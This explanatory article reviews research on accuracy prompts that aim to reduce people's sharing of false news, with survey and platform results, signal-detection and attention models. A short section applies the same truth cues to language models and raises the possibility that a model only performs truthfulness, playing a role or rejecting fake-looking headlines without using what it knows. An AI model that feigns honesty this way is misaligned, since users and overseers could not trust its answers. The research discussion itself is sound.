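# Accuracy prompts for people and for language models: do cues to consider truth reveal knowledge or change behaviour?

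## What is an accuracy prompt, and what would it mean for one to work?

An accuracy prompt is a short message or task that turns a person's attention to accuracy without saying which claims are false. Psychologists developed these prompts, which they also call accuracy nudges, to reduce the spread of false news on social media. People who build and use language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, now give them similar cues, such as an instruction to be truthful or a warning that a document may contain falsehoods. The hope in both cases is that the person or model can already tell many true claims from false ones, and will use that ability when reminded.

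The research on people began with a mismatch between what they believe and what they pass on. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) showed 36 news headlines from social media to about a thousand Americans who sometimes shared political content. Half the headlines were true and half were fabricated; half suited Democrats and half suited Republicans. The researchers asked some participants whether each headline was accurate and the others whether they would consider sharing it. The accuracy group rated true headlines as accurate 55.9 percentage points more often than false ones, but the sharing group was only 5.9 points more willing to share true headlines than false ones. Politics mattered more in the sharing group, where participants were 19.3 points more willing to share headlines that suited their own side. One fabricated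 headline reported the arrest of over 500 "Migrant Caravaners" with suicide vests. Only 15.7% of Republicans in the accuracy group rated it as accurate, but 51.1% of those in the sharing group said they would consider sharing it.

One group judged whether headlines were accurate and another decided whether to share them, so the study does not show that any one person shared a headline they had judged false. But participants were randomly assigned to the groups, which makes the groups comparable. When the researchers asked participants how important it was to share only accurate content, the most common answer was "extremely important".

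The mismatch also appears outside politics. Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Developing an accuracy-prompt toolkit to reduce COVID-19 misinformation online*, found that people rated 67.7% of true pandemic headlines as accurate, compared with 40.9% of false ones. A separate group would have shared 54.1% of the true headlines and 48.3% of the false ones.

The gap between judging and sharing could also be explained by the wording of the two questions. The judging question began "To the best of your knowledge" and asked about a "claim", while the sharing question asked "Would you consider sharing this story online". The first wording encourages people to search their memory, and the second allows a looser answer. Bell and Buchner (2024), in *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions*, ran three experiments with 1,656 people in Germany and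 Britain, each of whom answered either the judging or the sharing question in one of the two wordings. The gap remained when the wording matched. But "to the best of your knowledge" in effect worked as an accuracy prompt in the sharing question, where people who read it separated true from false better than people who read "would you consider". The same change made no detectable difference to judgements of accuracy.

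### The two standard prompts

In the usual accuracy prompt, participants rate the accuracy of a single headline, unrelated to those that follow, before the sharing questions begin. Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, used one of four politically neutral headlines and told participants that the rating was for a pretest. This cover story was meant to limit demand effects, which are changes in behaviour that occur because people guess what the experimenter wants. Participants who think the rating belongs to another study have less reason to treat it as a hint about how to answer the sharing questions.

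The other standard prompt is a question about values. Before the sharing questions, participants say how important it is to them to share only accurate news on social media. The subject is more obvious in this version, so participants could more easily guess its purpose.

Neither prompt contains any information about the headlines that follow, and neither asks anyone to share less. If sharing improves afterwards, the knowledge behind the improvement must have come from the participant. Epstein and colleagues likewise conclude that a prompt helps people use an "existing — but often latent" capacity for telling true news from false, and act on a wish to do so that they already had.

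That account implies that people could tell true from false before the prompt, that they were not using this ability when they decided what to share, and that they wanted to share accurately all along. The judging group provides independent evidence for the first of these claims, because its members received no prompt beyond the question itself. Without such a group, "latent capacity" would be little more than a name for whatever the prompt improved. Psychologists disagree about whether inattention explains why people did not use the ability.

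### Telling true from false, or just sharing less

Counting only the false headlines people share can mislead, because a person who shares less of everything will also share fewer false ones. Researchers therefore show people both true and false headlines and compare the responses. Sharing discernment is the rate of sharing true headlines minus the rate of sharing false ones. Accuracy discernment is how much more accurate someone judges true headlines to be than false ones, when asked about accuracy directly. In the COVID-19 study, Pennycook and colleagues give the example of a person who shares 9 of 15 true headlines and 12 of 15 false ones, for a sharing discernment of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. Someone who shares the same 9 true headlines but only 3 false ones scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

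Signal detection theory separates two things that affect sharing. Discrimination is the ability to tell true items from false ones, and the response criterion is how readily a person accepts or shares items, whether true or false. Headlines can be arranged on a line by how shareable they seem to a reader. The true headlines form one bell curve, and the false headlines form another that sits somewhat lower on the line and overlaps the first. The reader shares whatever lies above a cut-off. Discrimination is the distance between the two curves, and the criterion is the position of the cut-off.

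Two formulas recover these quantities from the rates of sharing:

d′ = z(true) − z(false)

c = −[z(true) + z(false)] / 2

Here "true" and "false" are the proportions of true and false items that the reader shares. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the reader shares true and false items at the same rate. A positive c means that the reader is reluctant to share, and a negative c means the opposite.

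Suppose a reader sees 100 true and 100 false headlines and shares 40 of the true ones and 35 of the false ones. Since z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.35) is −0.39, d′ is 0.13 and c is 0.32 (calculated from unrounded values). Now suppose two prompts have the following effects.

| | True headlines shared | False headlines shared | Sharing discernment | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 40 | 35 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
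| After prompt A | 40 | 28 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| After prompt B | 33 | 28 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

Both prompts remove seven false headlines, a fifth of the total, so they would look equally effective in an experiment that showed people only false headlines. But prompt A removes no true headlines and more than doubles d′, while prompt B also removes seven true headlines and barely changes d′. Prompt B makes the reader warier but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. A platform that wanted fewer falsehoods in circulation, regardless of the effect on true headlines, might be content with either prompt, but only prompt A's results suggest that the reader has used their knowledge.

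Something like prompt B has turned up in practice. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, discuss online games that teach players the tricks of fake news. The games make players less likely to accept misinformation, but a reanalysis attributed the change to a stricter criterion rather than better discrimination. They also cite an experiment in which American Democrats and Republicans discriminated well between true and false political claims when judging them. When deciding what to share, the same participants used a much stricter criterion but discriminated at about chance level.

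Applying the same formulas to the percentages from Epstein and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment gives a d′ of about 0.69 for judging and 0.15 for sharing, though these percentages are averages over whole groups. The values of c are close together, at −0.11 for judging and −0.03 for sharing, so judging and sharing differed almost entirely in discrimination in that experiment.

Sharing discernment, the measure that most studies of accuracy prompts report, would have ranked prompts A and B correctly. But it can change even when a reader's ability to tell true from false does not. A reader with a d′ of 1 and a cut-off midway between the two curves shares 69% of true items and 31% of false ones, a discernment of 0.38. If the same reader moves the cut-off up by one standard deviation, the rates fall to 31% and 7% and discernment drops to 0.24, although d′ is still 1.

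Many sharing experiments ask people how likely they would be to share an item on a scale from 1 to 6. Rating scales like this make the problem worse, because people use the numbers differently. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, compare this to marking essays. When Higham moved from Canada to Britain, he lowered his average mark from about 70% to about 62% to match local practice, though he thought no less of the essays. In a model of a seven-point scale, Higham and colleagues kept the bell curves for true and false items one standard deviation apart and varied only how people used the numbers. The difference between the average ratings of true and false items was 1.00 when people spread their answers over the whole scale and 2.18 when they mostly answered 1 or 7.

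Their remedy is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. To draw the curve, a researcher treats each point on the scale in turn as the cut-off and plots the proportion of true items rated above it against the proportion of false items rated above it. The area under the curve is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. It is also the probability that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so people's habits in using the scale have little effect on it. Across the three patterns of scale use that Higham and colleagues modelled, AUC varied by only 0.019.

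An accuracy prompt can "work" in a weak sense, by reducing the sharing of false news, or in a stronger sense, by improving discrimination in what people share. The claim about latent capacity depends on the stronger sense. If the prompt adds no knowledge, discrimination in sharing should rise towards, but not much beyond, the level that people already reach when they judge accuracy. People in the COVID-19 experiment judged four in ten false headlines to be accurate, and a reminder to think about accuracy will not by itself stop people from sharing falsehoods they believe.

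### The same cues, given to a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose numerical settings are adjusted during training. Developers first train it to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing, including encyclopaedias and textbooks but also rumour, fiction and propaganda. Predicting this mixture well requires a great deal of information about what is true, and just as much about what different kinds of writers would say, whether or not it is true. Developers then train the network further to act as a helpful assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. After that, people steer it mostly with text. The model receives an instruction to be truthful as part of the same input as the headline or question that follows it.

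While the model processes this input, its layers compute long lists of numbers called activations. A researcher can record the activations for a set of true and false statements and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. If the probe also sorts new statements correctly, the activations contained information correlated with truth, whatever the model wrote in its answer. Psychologists have nothing comparable for a person scrolling through a news feed, and rely instead on the judging question.

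A truth cue is any text that tells or invites a language model to consider truth. The table shows three illustrative cues alongside the two human prompts.

| Who receives it | The cue | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Rate one unrelated headline for accuracy | A judgement about something else |
| A person | Say how important it is to you to share only accurate news | A statement of values |
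| A model | "Answer truthfully, and say when you do not know." | Truthful answers |
| A model | "Some of the documents below may contain false claims." | Nothing explicit; it is a forewarning |
| A model | "Before replying, rate how credible this post is from 0 to 10." | A judgement about the item itself |

The honesty instruction least resembles anything in the standard human experiments. The experimenter directly requests the behaviour that will be measured, and developers have trained the system to follow instructions. The credibility rating more closely resembles an experiment in which Pennycook and colleagues had participants judge the accuracy of every headline immediately before deciding whether to share it. That treatment is much more intensive than a single rating at the start.

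In *The Intervention Effect of Accuracy Prompt on Misinformation Sharing*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave accuracy prompts to GPT models and found that sharing discernment rose. They suggested that the prompts may shift a model's attention to truth and switch it into a more deliberate mode. On that reading, the prompt brings out latent knowledge, which is information the model holds and could use but which its ordinary answers or actions do not reflect. Another reading is that the change is performance, meaning that the model follows a cue or plays a role and so appears to care about truth, without making better use of what it knows. A rise in d′ rules out the simplest kind of performance, in which the model rejects more headlines of every kind. However, a model could also raise its d′ by rejecting headlines that are written like fake news, without using any information about the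 events they describe.

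## How much do accuracy prompts change what people share?

In surveys, a typical accuracy prompt makes Americans about a tenth less willing to share false headlines and barely changes their willingness to share true ones. The effect is smaller on social media and may not outlast the browsing session. Published figures range from a near tripling of sharing discernment to a 2.6% fall in the sharing of misinformation. Much of that variation comes from differences in what each figure measures and in its baseline.

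### The first experiments and a replication

In mid-March 2020, Pennycook and colleagues asked 856 Americans how likely they would be to share 15 true and 15 false headlines about COVID-19. A randomly chosen group first received the standard headline-rating prompt. The researchers rescaled the six-point answers to run from 0 (extremely unlikely) to 1 (extremely likely). On that scale, the prompt raised sharing discernment by 0.039, to 2.8 times the control group's level.

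The multiple sounds large because the control group was hardly more willing to share true headlines than false ones, a difference that chance could explain. Even a small gain is a large multiple of a baseline that close to zero.

Pennycook and colleagues' 2021 experiments used political headlines. In the first two, with 727 and 780 people, the prompt roughly doubled sharing discernment. Willingness to share false headlines fell by 5.5 and 5.8 points on a 100-point scale, while willingness to share true ones changed by less than a point. A third experiment, with 1,268 people matched to the American population, added a group who rated how funny a headline was. Rating humour did not improve sharing, so simply rating something before the task does not explain the benefit. The standard question about values also raised discernment, by 0.038, compared with 0.054 for rating a headline's accuracy.

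Pennycook and colleagues then tried the prompt on Twitter. They chose 5,379 users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-leaning sites that fact-checkers rate as untrustworthy, and sent each a private message asking them to rate the accuracy of one non-political headline. Users received the message at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had received it with those who had not yet. They used fact-checkers' ratings to score each news source's quality from 0 to 1. Before the message, the sources these users shared averaged 0.34, between Breitbart at 0.16 and Fox News at 0.39. After it, average quality rose by 4.8%, which would take a score of 0.34 to about 0.36.

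Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated the COVID-19 experiment for a large replication project at the Center for Open Science. They registered their plan in advance and kept the original procedure and most of the headlines. The first stage, with 701 people, had a 90% chance of detecting an effect three quarters the size of the original. It detected no effect, and discernment rose by only 0.005. As planned, they then recruited 882 more participants. Across all 1,583 people, the prompt raised discernment by 0.015. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in sixty, though the researchers did not correct for testing the data twice.

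Roozenbeek and colleagues describe the effect in their replication as about half the original, because discernment in the prompted group was 1.4 times that of the control group instead of 2.8 times. The raw gain in discernment was closer to two fifths of the original, at 0.015 compared with 0.039. They suggest the effect may have been smaller because people had become better at recognising falsehoods about the pandemic by the time of the replication, and the control group did start from a higher level. Other possible reasons they give are that the participants came from a different survey company and that some headlines were new.

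The two experiments also differed in which headlines produced the gain. In the original, it came mainly from a greater willingness to share true headlines, although the team had predicted that people would share fewer false ones. In the replication, the average rating for false headlines was 2.89 out of 6 with the prompt and 3.04 without it. True headlines also scored slightly lower with the prompt, at 3.15 compared with 3.23, a difference that chance could easily explain. If that second difference is real, the prompt made people a little less willing to share headlines of either kind as well as better at separating true from false, a mixture of prompts A and B in the earlier table.

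### What twenty experiments show together

Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled 20 experiments that their own research group ran between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 American participants. They included 11 experiments that the group had not published, which removes the usual worry that researchers report only their successes. But pooling cannot correct for anything the experiments have in common, such as how the group chose headlines. Only one outside replication, by Roozenbeek and colleagues, met their criteria. Adding it made little difference, though one study among 21 could hardly have changed the result much.

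On the scale from 0 to 1, the prompts lowered willingness to share false headlines by 0.034 from a baseline of 0.341, a fall of 10%. Willingness to share true headlines started at 0.396 and did not change detectably. Sharing discernment therefore rose by 0.038 from a baseline of only 0.053, an increase of 72% that reflects the same change in behaviour as the 10% fall.

If the ratings had been yes-or-no choices, people would have shared about 34 of every 100 false headlines without a prompt and 31 with one, and about 40 of every 100 true headlines either way. Treating the average ratings as proportions also gives a rough estimate of discrimination between true and false headlines: d′ rises from 0.15 to 0.26 with a prompt, while the criterion c changes little, from 0.34 to 0.37. So the prompts do more than make people cautious, but discrimination remains well below the 0.69 that people reached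 when they judged COVID-19 headlines directly.

The most common prompt, which asks people to rate the accuracy of one headline, cut willingness to share false headlines by 8%. Combining it with other prompts cut willingness by 16.5%, but the two figures come from different sets of experiments. The gain in discernment also varied between experiments more than chance would explain. It was larger among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, than in samples that resembled the American population. In its 2025 consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, the American Psychological Association describes the pooled effect as small and notes that not every experiment showed an effect.

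### Do the prompts work on American conservatives?

In the 2021 political experiments, the prompt raised sharing discernment by 0.069 among Democrats and 0.035 among Republicans. In the replication, the gains were 0.020 and 0.008, and the Republican gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The replication had fewer than half as many Republicans as Democrats, so its estimate for Republicans was less precise. The difference between the parties was also not statistically significant, so the result does not show that they respond differently.

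In 2022 Sander van der Linden, who had co-written the replication, and colleagues wrote to the journal that had published the COVID-19 study, arguing that accuracy prompts had "little to no effect" on American conservatives. The criticism mattered because much of the research on misinformation in the United States concerns material from the political right, so a prompt that didn't work on conservatives wouldn't work on many of the people it was meant for.

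The two camps then analysed the same data together, an arrangement called an adversarial collaboration. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (Martel and colleagues, 2024) combined 21 studies with 27,828 participants. The teams ran 70 versions of the analysis to see whether the answer depended on how they defined a conservative (by ideology, party or vote), which participants they excluded and which prompts they counted.

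Accuracy prompts improved sharing discernment among Republicans or conservatives in all 70 analyses, but in half of them the effect was significantly weaker than among Democrats or liberals. Fleischman (2024) reports in *Collaboration finds accuracy 'nudges' decrease misinformation-sharing on both sides*, an account from Cornell University, that the prompts reduced the sharing of falsehoods by 3.3% to 14.6% among Republicans and by 7.6% to 19.1% among Democrats.

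The results did not support the claim of little to no effect, but the single-headline rating, which van der Linden's team had named as a critical test, did work less well on Republicans. Pennycook's team had treated all 70 analyses as relevant, and could point out that the partisan difference appeared or disappeared depending on the method. The analyses reuse the same data, so the 35 significant results are not 35 independent confirmations. Gordon Pennycook told Fleischman that the teams never agreed on whether the effect is truly smaller for Republicans, but that if it is, "it's not to such a degree that it would be easy to detect".

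### Which prompts work, and on whom?

In *Developing an accuracy-prompt toolkit to reduce COVID-19 misinformation online*, Epstein and colleagues compared eight prompts in a survey of 9,070 Americans. The headline rating, the question about values and a set of four tips for spotting false news each raised sharing discernment by about 3 percentage points, roughly half of its starting level. A longer exercise, in which people rated several unrelated headlines and learned after each whether they were right, raised it by about 6 points. That exercise may also teach people what false news looks like, so attention alone may not explain its larger effect.

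Two messages about what other people think had no detectable effect on sharing discernment when used alone. One said that over 80% of past respondents considered it important to think about accuracy before sharing. The other added that Democrats and Republicans agreed on this. The second message may have helped when the researchers combined it with the question about participants' own values.

In the toolkit experiment, discernment was about 21 percentage points lower when people decided what to share than when they judged accuracy. A short prompt closed 3 points of that gap, or one seventh, and the longer exercise closed less than a third. The prompts had larger effects on people who paid attention to the survey, did well on a test of reflective thinking or cared more about sharing accurate news.

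Arechar and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, tested a prompt on more than 34,000 people and found that it reduced the sharing of false claims by 9.4%. According to the American Psychological Association's statement, the prompt improved sharing in some countries, but not in those where people professed more belief in misinformation. This fits the idea that a prompt can only help people act on doubts they already have. A replication of the COVID-19 experiment with 1,049 people in Kyrgyzstan found no effect, and parallel replications in India and the United States had mixed results.

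Most of these experiments show people equal numbers of true and false headlines, but false ones are much rarer in an ordinary news feed. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* (2024) provides evidence that a prompt can still work when few posts are false. But that prompt was unusually blunt. It told participants that spreading misinformation is widely accepted to be wrong and asked them to consider the accuracy of the next headline, so they could easily have guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

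Two studies from 2025 tested accuracy prompts on teenagers. In *Trust issues*, a prompt made older adolescents less likely to share inaccurate websites and more likely to share accurate ones. In a separate task, it had no effect at any age on which online sources participants chose to trust. In *Good news or bad news?*, Wang, Jin and Li (2025) gave Chinese high school students a prompt that included a hint that positive stories are more likely to be false. The students became less willing to share false headlines, but also slightly less willing to share true ones, which Wang and colleagues consider an acceptable trade-off. The size of the effect is very uncertain because the experiment had only 40 students, and the prompt did more than direct attention to accuracy, since it also described what false news looks like.

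### Trials on Facebook and Twitter

Survey participants know they are in a study, and their answers about what they would share have no consequences for them. Lin, Pennycook and colleagues at Meta and several universities ran two large trials of prompts that appeared as ordinary advertisements, reported in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (2024).

Meta's researchers ran the Facebook trial in January and February 2023 with 33,043,471 American users. For about half of them, chosen at random, accuracy prompts replaced an average of 3.2 advertisements over three weeks. Some prompts gave tips for thinking critically before sharing, and others were a nine-second video or a poll about the importance of accuracy. The researchers counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers, a panel of users or Facebook's software had flagged it.

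In the week before the trial, 93.5% of users had shared no misinformation, and the prompts had no detectable effect on this group. Among the remaining 6.5%, 2.19% of the control group shared misinformation in the hour after the first advertisement, compared with 2.13% of the prompted group. The absolute difference is 0.057 percentage points (calculated from unrounded rates), or about six people in every 10,000. The relative difference is 2.6%.

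| Measure | Without a prompt | Absolute change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to share false headlines, 20 pooled surveys (scale of 0 to 100) | 34.1 | −3.4 | −10% |
| Sharing discernment, same surveys | 5.3 | +3.8 | +72% |
| Recent sharers on Facebook who shared misinformation within the hour | 2.19% | −0.057 points | −2.6% |
| All Facebook users in the trial who did so | 0.21% | −0.004 points | −1.8% |

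A relative figure makes it easier to compare groups with very different habits, but it does not show how many false posts a prompt will prevent. At the rate in the third row, Facebook would have to prompt about 1,750 recent sharers to stop one of them from sharing misinformation in the next hour.

The effect seemed specific to misinformation. Among recent sharers, flagged posts fell by about 3%, while other posts fell by 0.6%, a drop that could be due to chance.

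It is less clear whether prompts work on the heaviest spreaders of misinformation. In *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* (2022), Pennycook and Rand acknowledged that they could not tell whether their surveys included such people. Meta oversampled users who had repeatedly shared misinformation. Among those who had also shared some in the week before the trial, 7.31% of the control group and 7.21% of the prompted group did so again within the hour. This relative fall of 1.4%, calculated from the published counts, is too small to distinguish from chance, even with more than 130,000 people in each group.

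The academic researchers ran the Twitter trial in 2021 and 2022. Its main result comes from three experiments with 75,763 active users who had recently shared links to low-quality news sites, posts about a "deep state" or hashtags from a Canadian anti-vaccination protest. The researchers sent the prompted users about three video advertisements a day for at least eight days. These users shared 3.7% less low-quality content than the control group. Only about 60% of them saw an advertisement, and the researchers estimate that those who did shared 6.3% less.

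In a fourth experiment, the researchers found no effect on 81,290 users who had shared low-quality news in the past but not recently. When they pooled all four experiments, the estimated fall was under 1% and could be due to chance. Treating the fourth group separately is reasonable because people who were not going to share misinformation cannot share less of it, and the Facebook trial showed the same pattern. But the 3.7% and 6.3% figures apply only to recent sharers. Even among them, the proportion of posts that were low-quality did not change detectably, so the evidence for better discernment is weaker here than in the surveys.

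The effect would probably be smaller on a platform than in a survey, because users scroll past advertisements and software that flags misinformation makes mistakes that reduce the measured difference between groups. Facebook later asked users whether they had thought about the accuracy of posts in the previous two weeks, and the prompts had raised the proportion who said yes by only 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. Lin and Pennycook argue that small effects could grow across a network, because a post that one person does not share never reaches that person's followers, but neither trial measured this.

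An intervention can appear to have no effect because few people see it. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) ran advertisements on X (formerly Twitter) that showed a video about manipulation rather than an accuracy prompt. They found no effect, but only about 7.5% of the users they targeted had seen the video. They attribute the result to this low exposure and do not conclude that the video is ineffective.

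### How quickly does the effect fade?

The effect fades little within a single survey. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden found weak evidence that their prompt worked mainly on the first few of 30 headlines. Pennycook and Rand checked this in eight experiments with 10,236 people. The gain in discernment was 0.065 for the first four headlines and 0.045 for the rest, with no sign of a further decline.

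The evidence is thinner over longer periods. The private messages in the first Twitter experiment improved what people shared over the following 24 hours. The Facebook trial found an effect in the first hour but none over the full three weeks, during which about 73% of recent sharers in both groups shared misinformation at least once more. One or two prompts a week were evidently too few to change sharing over that time. Lin and Pennycook think a single prompt probably does little beyond the browsing session in which it appears, but they did not report results for periods between one hour and three weeks. In their trials on X, Roozenbeek and colleagues got different results depending on whether they counted posts over one hour, six hours or a day.

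Repetition seems to help. In the Twitter trial, the effect did not weaken over campaigns of 8 to 22 days, perhaps because the researchers rotated 50 videos so that users would not learn to ignore them. Hause Lin argues in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (2026) that prompts designed to reach more people over longer periods could have a much larger effect. But in the Twitter trial, the closest to such a campaign, the estimated effect on recent sharers who saw the advertisements was only 6.3%.

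## Why do accuracy prompts work on people, when they do?

Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, whose research group ran most of the early experiments, think social media distracts people from accuracy and a prompt brings their attention back to it. Other researchers put more weight on habit, partisan motives or sincere mistakes to explain why people share false news. Participants may also respond to a prompt partly because they want to appear careful to the researchers.

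### The limited-attention model

People have several reasons to share a post. It may be true, it may amuse their friends, or it may make their political side look good. Economists model this kind of choice as a sum of payoffs, each weighted by how much the person cares about it. Pennycook and colleagues add the restriction that people can think about only some of these payoffs at once. In the version they applied to their experiments, the value of sharing a post x is

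U(x) = −a₁β_F F(x) + a₂β_P P(x) + a₃β_H H(x)

F is how false the post seems, P is how well it suits the reader's politics, and H is how funny it is, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The β terms measure how much the reader dislikes sharing falsehoods and how much they value political agreement and humour. Each a term is 1 if the reader pays attention to that feature and 0 if not, and only two of the three can be 1 at a time. In the simplest version, the reader shares the post whenever U is above zero.

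Preferences stay fixed in this model, while attention shifts with the situation. An accuracy prompt makes it more likely that a₁ equals 1.

Suppose a false headline makes the reader's party look good and is funny, so that F, P and H all equal 1. Let β_P be 0.6 and β_H be 0.3. The table gives the value of sharing the headline for two invented readers, one who cares a lot about accuracy and one who cares little.

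| What the reader considers | Cares a lot (β_F = 1) | Cares little (β_F = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and politics | −0.4, does not share | 0.4, shares |
| Accuracy and humour | −0.7, does not share | 0.1, shares |
| Politics and humour | 0.9, shares | 0.9, shares |

If the first reader considers accuracy 40% of the time, they will share the headline 60% of the time. A prompt that makes them consider accuracy 50% of the time lowers their sharing to 50%. The second reader always shares the headline, with or without a prompt. If the headline were true, F would be 0 and every value in the table would be positive, so the prompt would change nothing for either reader. The model therefore reproduces the usual survey result, in which prompts reduce the sharing of false headlines but not of true ones.

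Accuracy prompts also test why people share falsehoods. If people did so only because they cared more about politics or jokes than about accuracy, reminding them about accuracy would make no difference.

Pennycook and colleagues fitted a smoother version of the model to two of their political survey experiments, using other people's ratings of how plausible, partisan and funny each headline was. They estimated that participants cared about accuracy at least as much as about politics. They also estimated that an unprompted participant had a 40% chance of considering accuracy in one experiment and a 60% chance in the other, and that the prompt raised this chance in both. The model's predictions correlated with actual answers at 0.86 and 0.80.

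In their supplement, Pennycook and colleagues also tried a version of their model in which people pay more attention to whatever they care about more. It fitted the data equally well, but put the chance that people considered accuracy in the first experiment at 7% instead of 40%. In the other experiment the estimate hardly changed, at 61%. Both versions imply that people often overlook accuracy, but we can't tell from the data how often.

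The fit is also not evidence that prompts don't change preferences, because the researchers assumed this when they estimated the model. Their separate evidence is that prompted and unprompted participants gave similar answers when asked after the experiment how important it is to share only accurate news. That question may not be sensitive enough to detect a brief change in how much someone values accuracy.

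The attention account predicts more specifically that a prompt will have the largest effect on headlines that people would recognise as false if they thought about them. In three survey experiments, the correlation between a headline's perceived accuracy and the effect of the prompt on sharing it ranged from 0.61 to 0.71. By contrast, rating a headline for humour did not make participants less willing to share unfunny headlines. The account can explain this, since drawing attention to a feature should change little if people do not care much about it when they share news.

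### How much false sharing comes from inattention?

Pennycook and colleagues also tried to divide the sharing of false headlines into inattention, confusion and deliberate sharing. They recruited 710 Americans and based their main analysis on the roughly 400 who said they would consider sharing political content. One group said whether they would share each of 24 headlines. The other rated the accuracy of each headline immediately before deciding whether to share it.

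The researchers assumed that nobody in the second group could overlook accuracy, so they attributed any fall in the sharing of false headlines to the removal of inattention. They then used the accuracy ratings to divide up the false headlines that people still shared. If F_control and F_rated are the proportions of false headlines that the two groups shared, the calculation is

inattention = (F_control − F_rated) / F_control

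confusion = (proportion of F_rated that people rated accurate) × F_rated / F_control

deliberate sharing = (proportion of F_rated that people rated inaccurate) × F_rated / F_control

For every 100 false headlines that the control group shared, the group that rated accuracy shared about 49, of which they had just rated 33 as accurate and 16 as inaccurate. Inattention therefore accounts for an estimated 51% of the control group's sharing of false headlines, confusion for 33% and deliberate sharing for 16%. The 95% confidence interval for inattention is wide, from 38% to 62%, and chance could explain the difference between inattention and confusion.

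The researchers thought of this analysis only after running the experiment, although their two rounds of data gave very similar results. A larger problem is that the analysis assumes rating a headline only removes inattention. Someone who has just marked a headline as inaccurate may be embarrassed to say they would share it. The extra question may also make people more careful in general. *Confidence ratings increase response thresholds in decision making* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that, in a different kind of decision task, asking people after each choice how confident they were made them slower and more accurate. If accuracy ratings have similar side effects, the 51% figure overstates the role of inattention.

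By comparison, the standard prompt cuts willingness to share false headlines by only about 8%. One rating may direct attention weakly and for only some of the headlines that follow, or the constant ratings may have changed more than attention.

Confusion and inattention are also harder to separate than the calculation implies. In *The social media context interferes with truth discernment* (Epstein, Sirlin and colleagues, 2023), 3,157 Americans saw political and COVID-19 headlines. Some only judged accuracy, while others also said whether they would share each headline. Those who did both were worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Thinking about sharing seems to impair people's judgement of accuracy, as well as keeping them from acting on it. Participants in Pennycook and colleagues' experiment were also thinking about sharing when they rated accuracy, so the task may have caused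 some of the confusion in their answers.

The proportions must also depend on the headlines. Pennycook and colleagues used fabricated political stories, many of which people find implausible when asked. More convincing falsehoods would cause more confusion, leaving less for a prompt to correct. In *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, a study of Chinese readers, participants were more willing to share a debunked claim when they had misjudged it as true. They too had judged each claim before deciding whether to share it, which may have made them attend to accuracy more than usual.

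### Thinking longer or thinking differently

An accuracy prompt could improve what people share by making them think for longer, or by making them give accuracy more weight without thinking for longer. Either would raise discernment, so researchers cannot tell the two apart from sharing choices alone, but the time people take to choose can help.

Drift-diffusion models use both kinds of data and treat a quick decision as the gradual build-up of noisy evidence for one of two options. A person looking at a headline might recall what they know about the topic or imagine how friends will react, and each thought pushes them towards sharing or skipping. They decide when the running total reaches one of two boundaries, one for sharing and one for skipping. The distance between the boundaries, a, represents caution, because a wider gap requires more evidence. The drift rate, v, is the average speed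 and direction of the build-up. The starting point represents any leaning towards sharing or skipping before the evidence comes in.

Call a choice discerning if the person shares a true headline or skips a false one, and let a positive drift rate push towards discerning choices. If the person starts midway between the boundaries and the noise has a standard size of 1, then

proportion of discerning choices = 1 / (1 + e^(−va))

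average decision time = (a / 2v) × tanh(va / 2)

where tanh is a standard mathematical function, the hyperbolic tangent. The numbers below are illustrative, and the times leave out reading the headline and pressing the button.

| | Boundary a | Drift rate v | Discerning choices | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a prompt | 2 | 0.50 | 73% | 0.92 seconds |
| More caution | 3 | 0.50 | 82% | 1.91 seconds |
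| More weight on accuracy | 2 | 0.75 | 82% | 0.85 seconds |

Both changes improve choices by the same amount, but more caution doubles the decision time, while a higher drift rate slightly shortens it.

Lin, Bear and colleagues (2022) summarise an analysis of this kind in *Using drift-diffusion models to understand misinformation sharing behavior*, covering 5,633 people in six experiments with the standard headline rating. The prompt increased the influence of a headline's truth on the drift rate. It did not widen the boundary, so prompted people did not deliberate more. Lin, Pennycook and Rand published the full analysis in *Thinking more or thinking differently?* (2023) and concluded that prompted people think differently, which counts against the popular idea that a prompt switches people from gut reaction to slow reasoning.

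Slower reasoning might not have helped much anyway. *Thinking in Vain* combined data from 2,428 people working on reasoning problems in which people tend to rely on stereotypes. Those with a strong bias corrected few of their errors by thinking longer, because the evidence they were accumulating already favoured the wrong answer.

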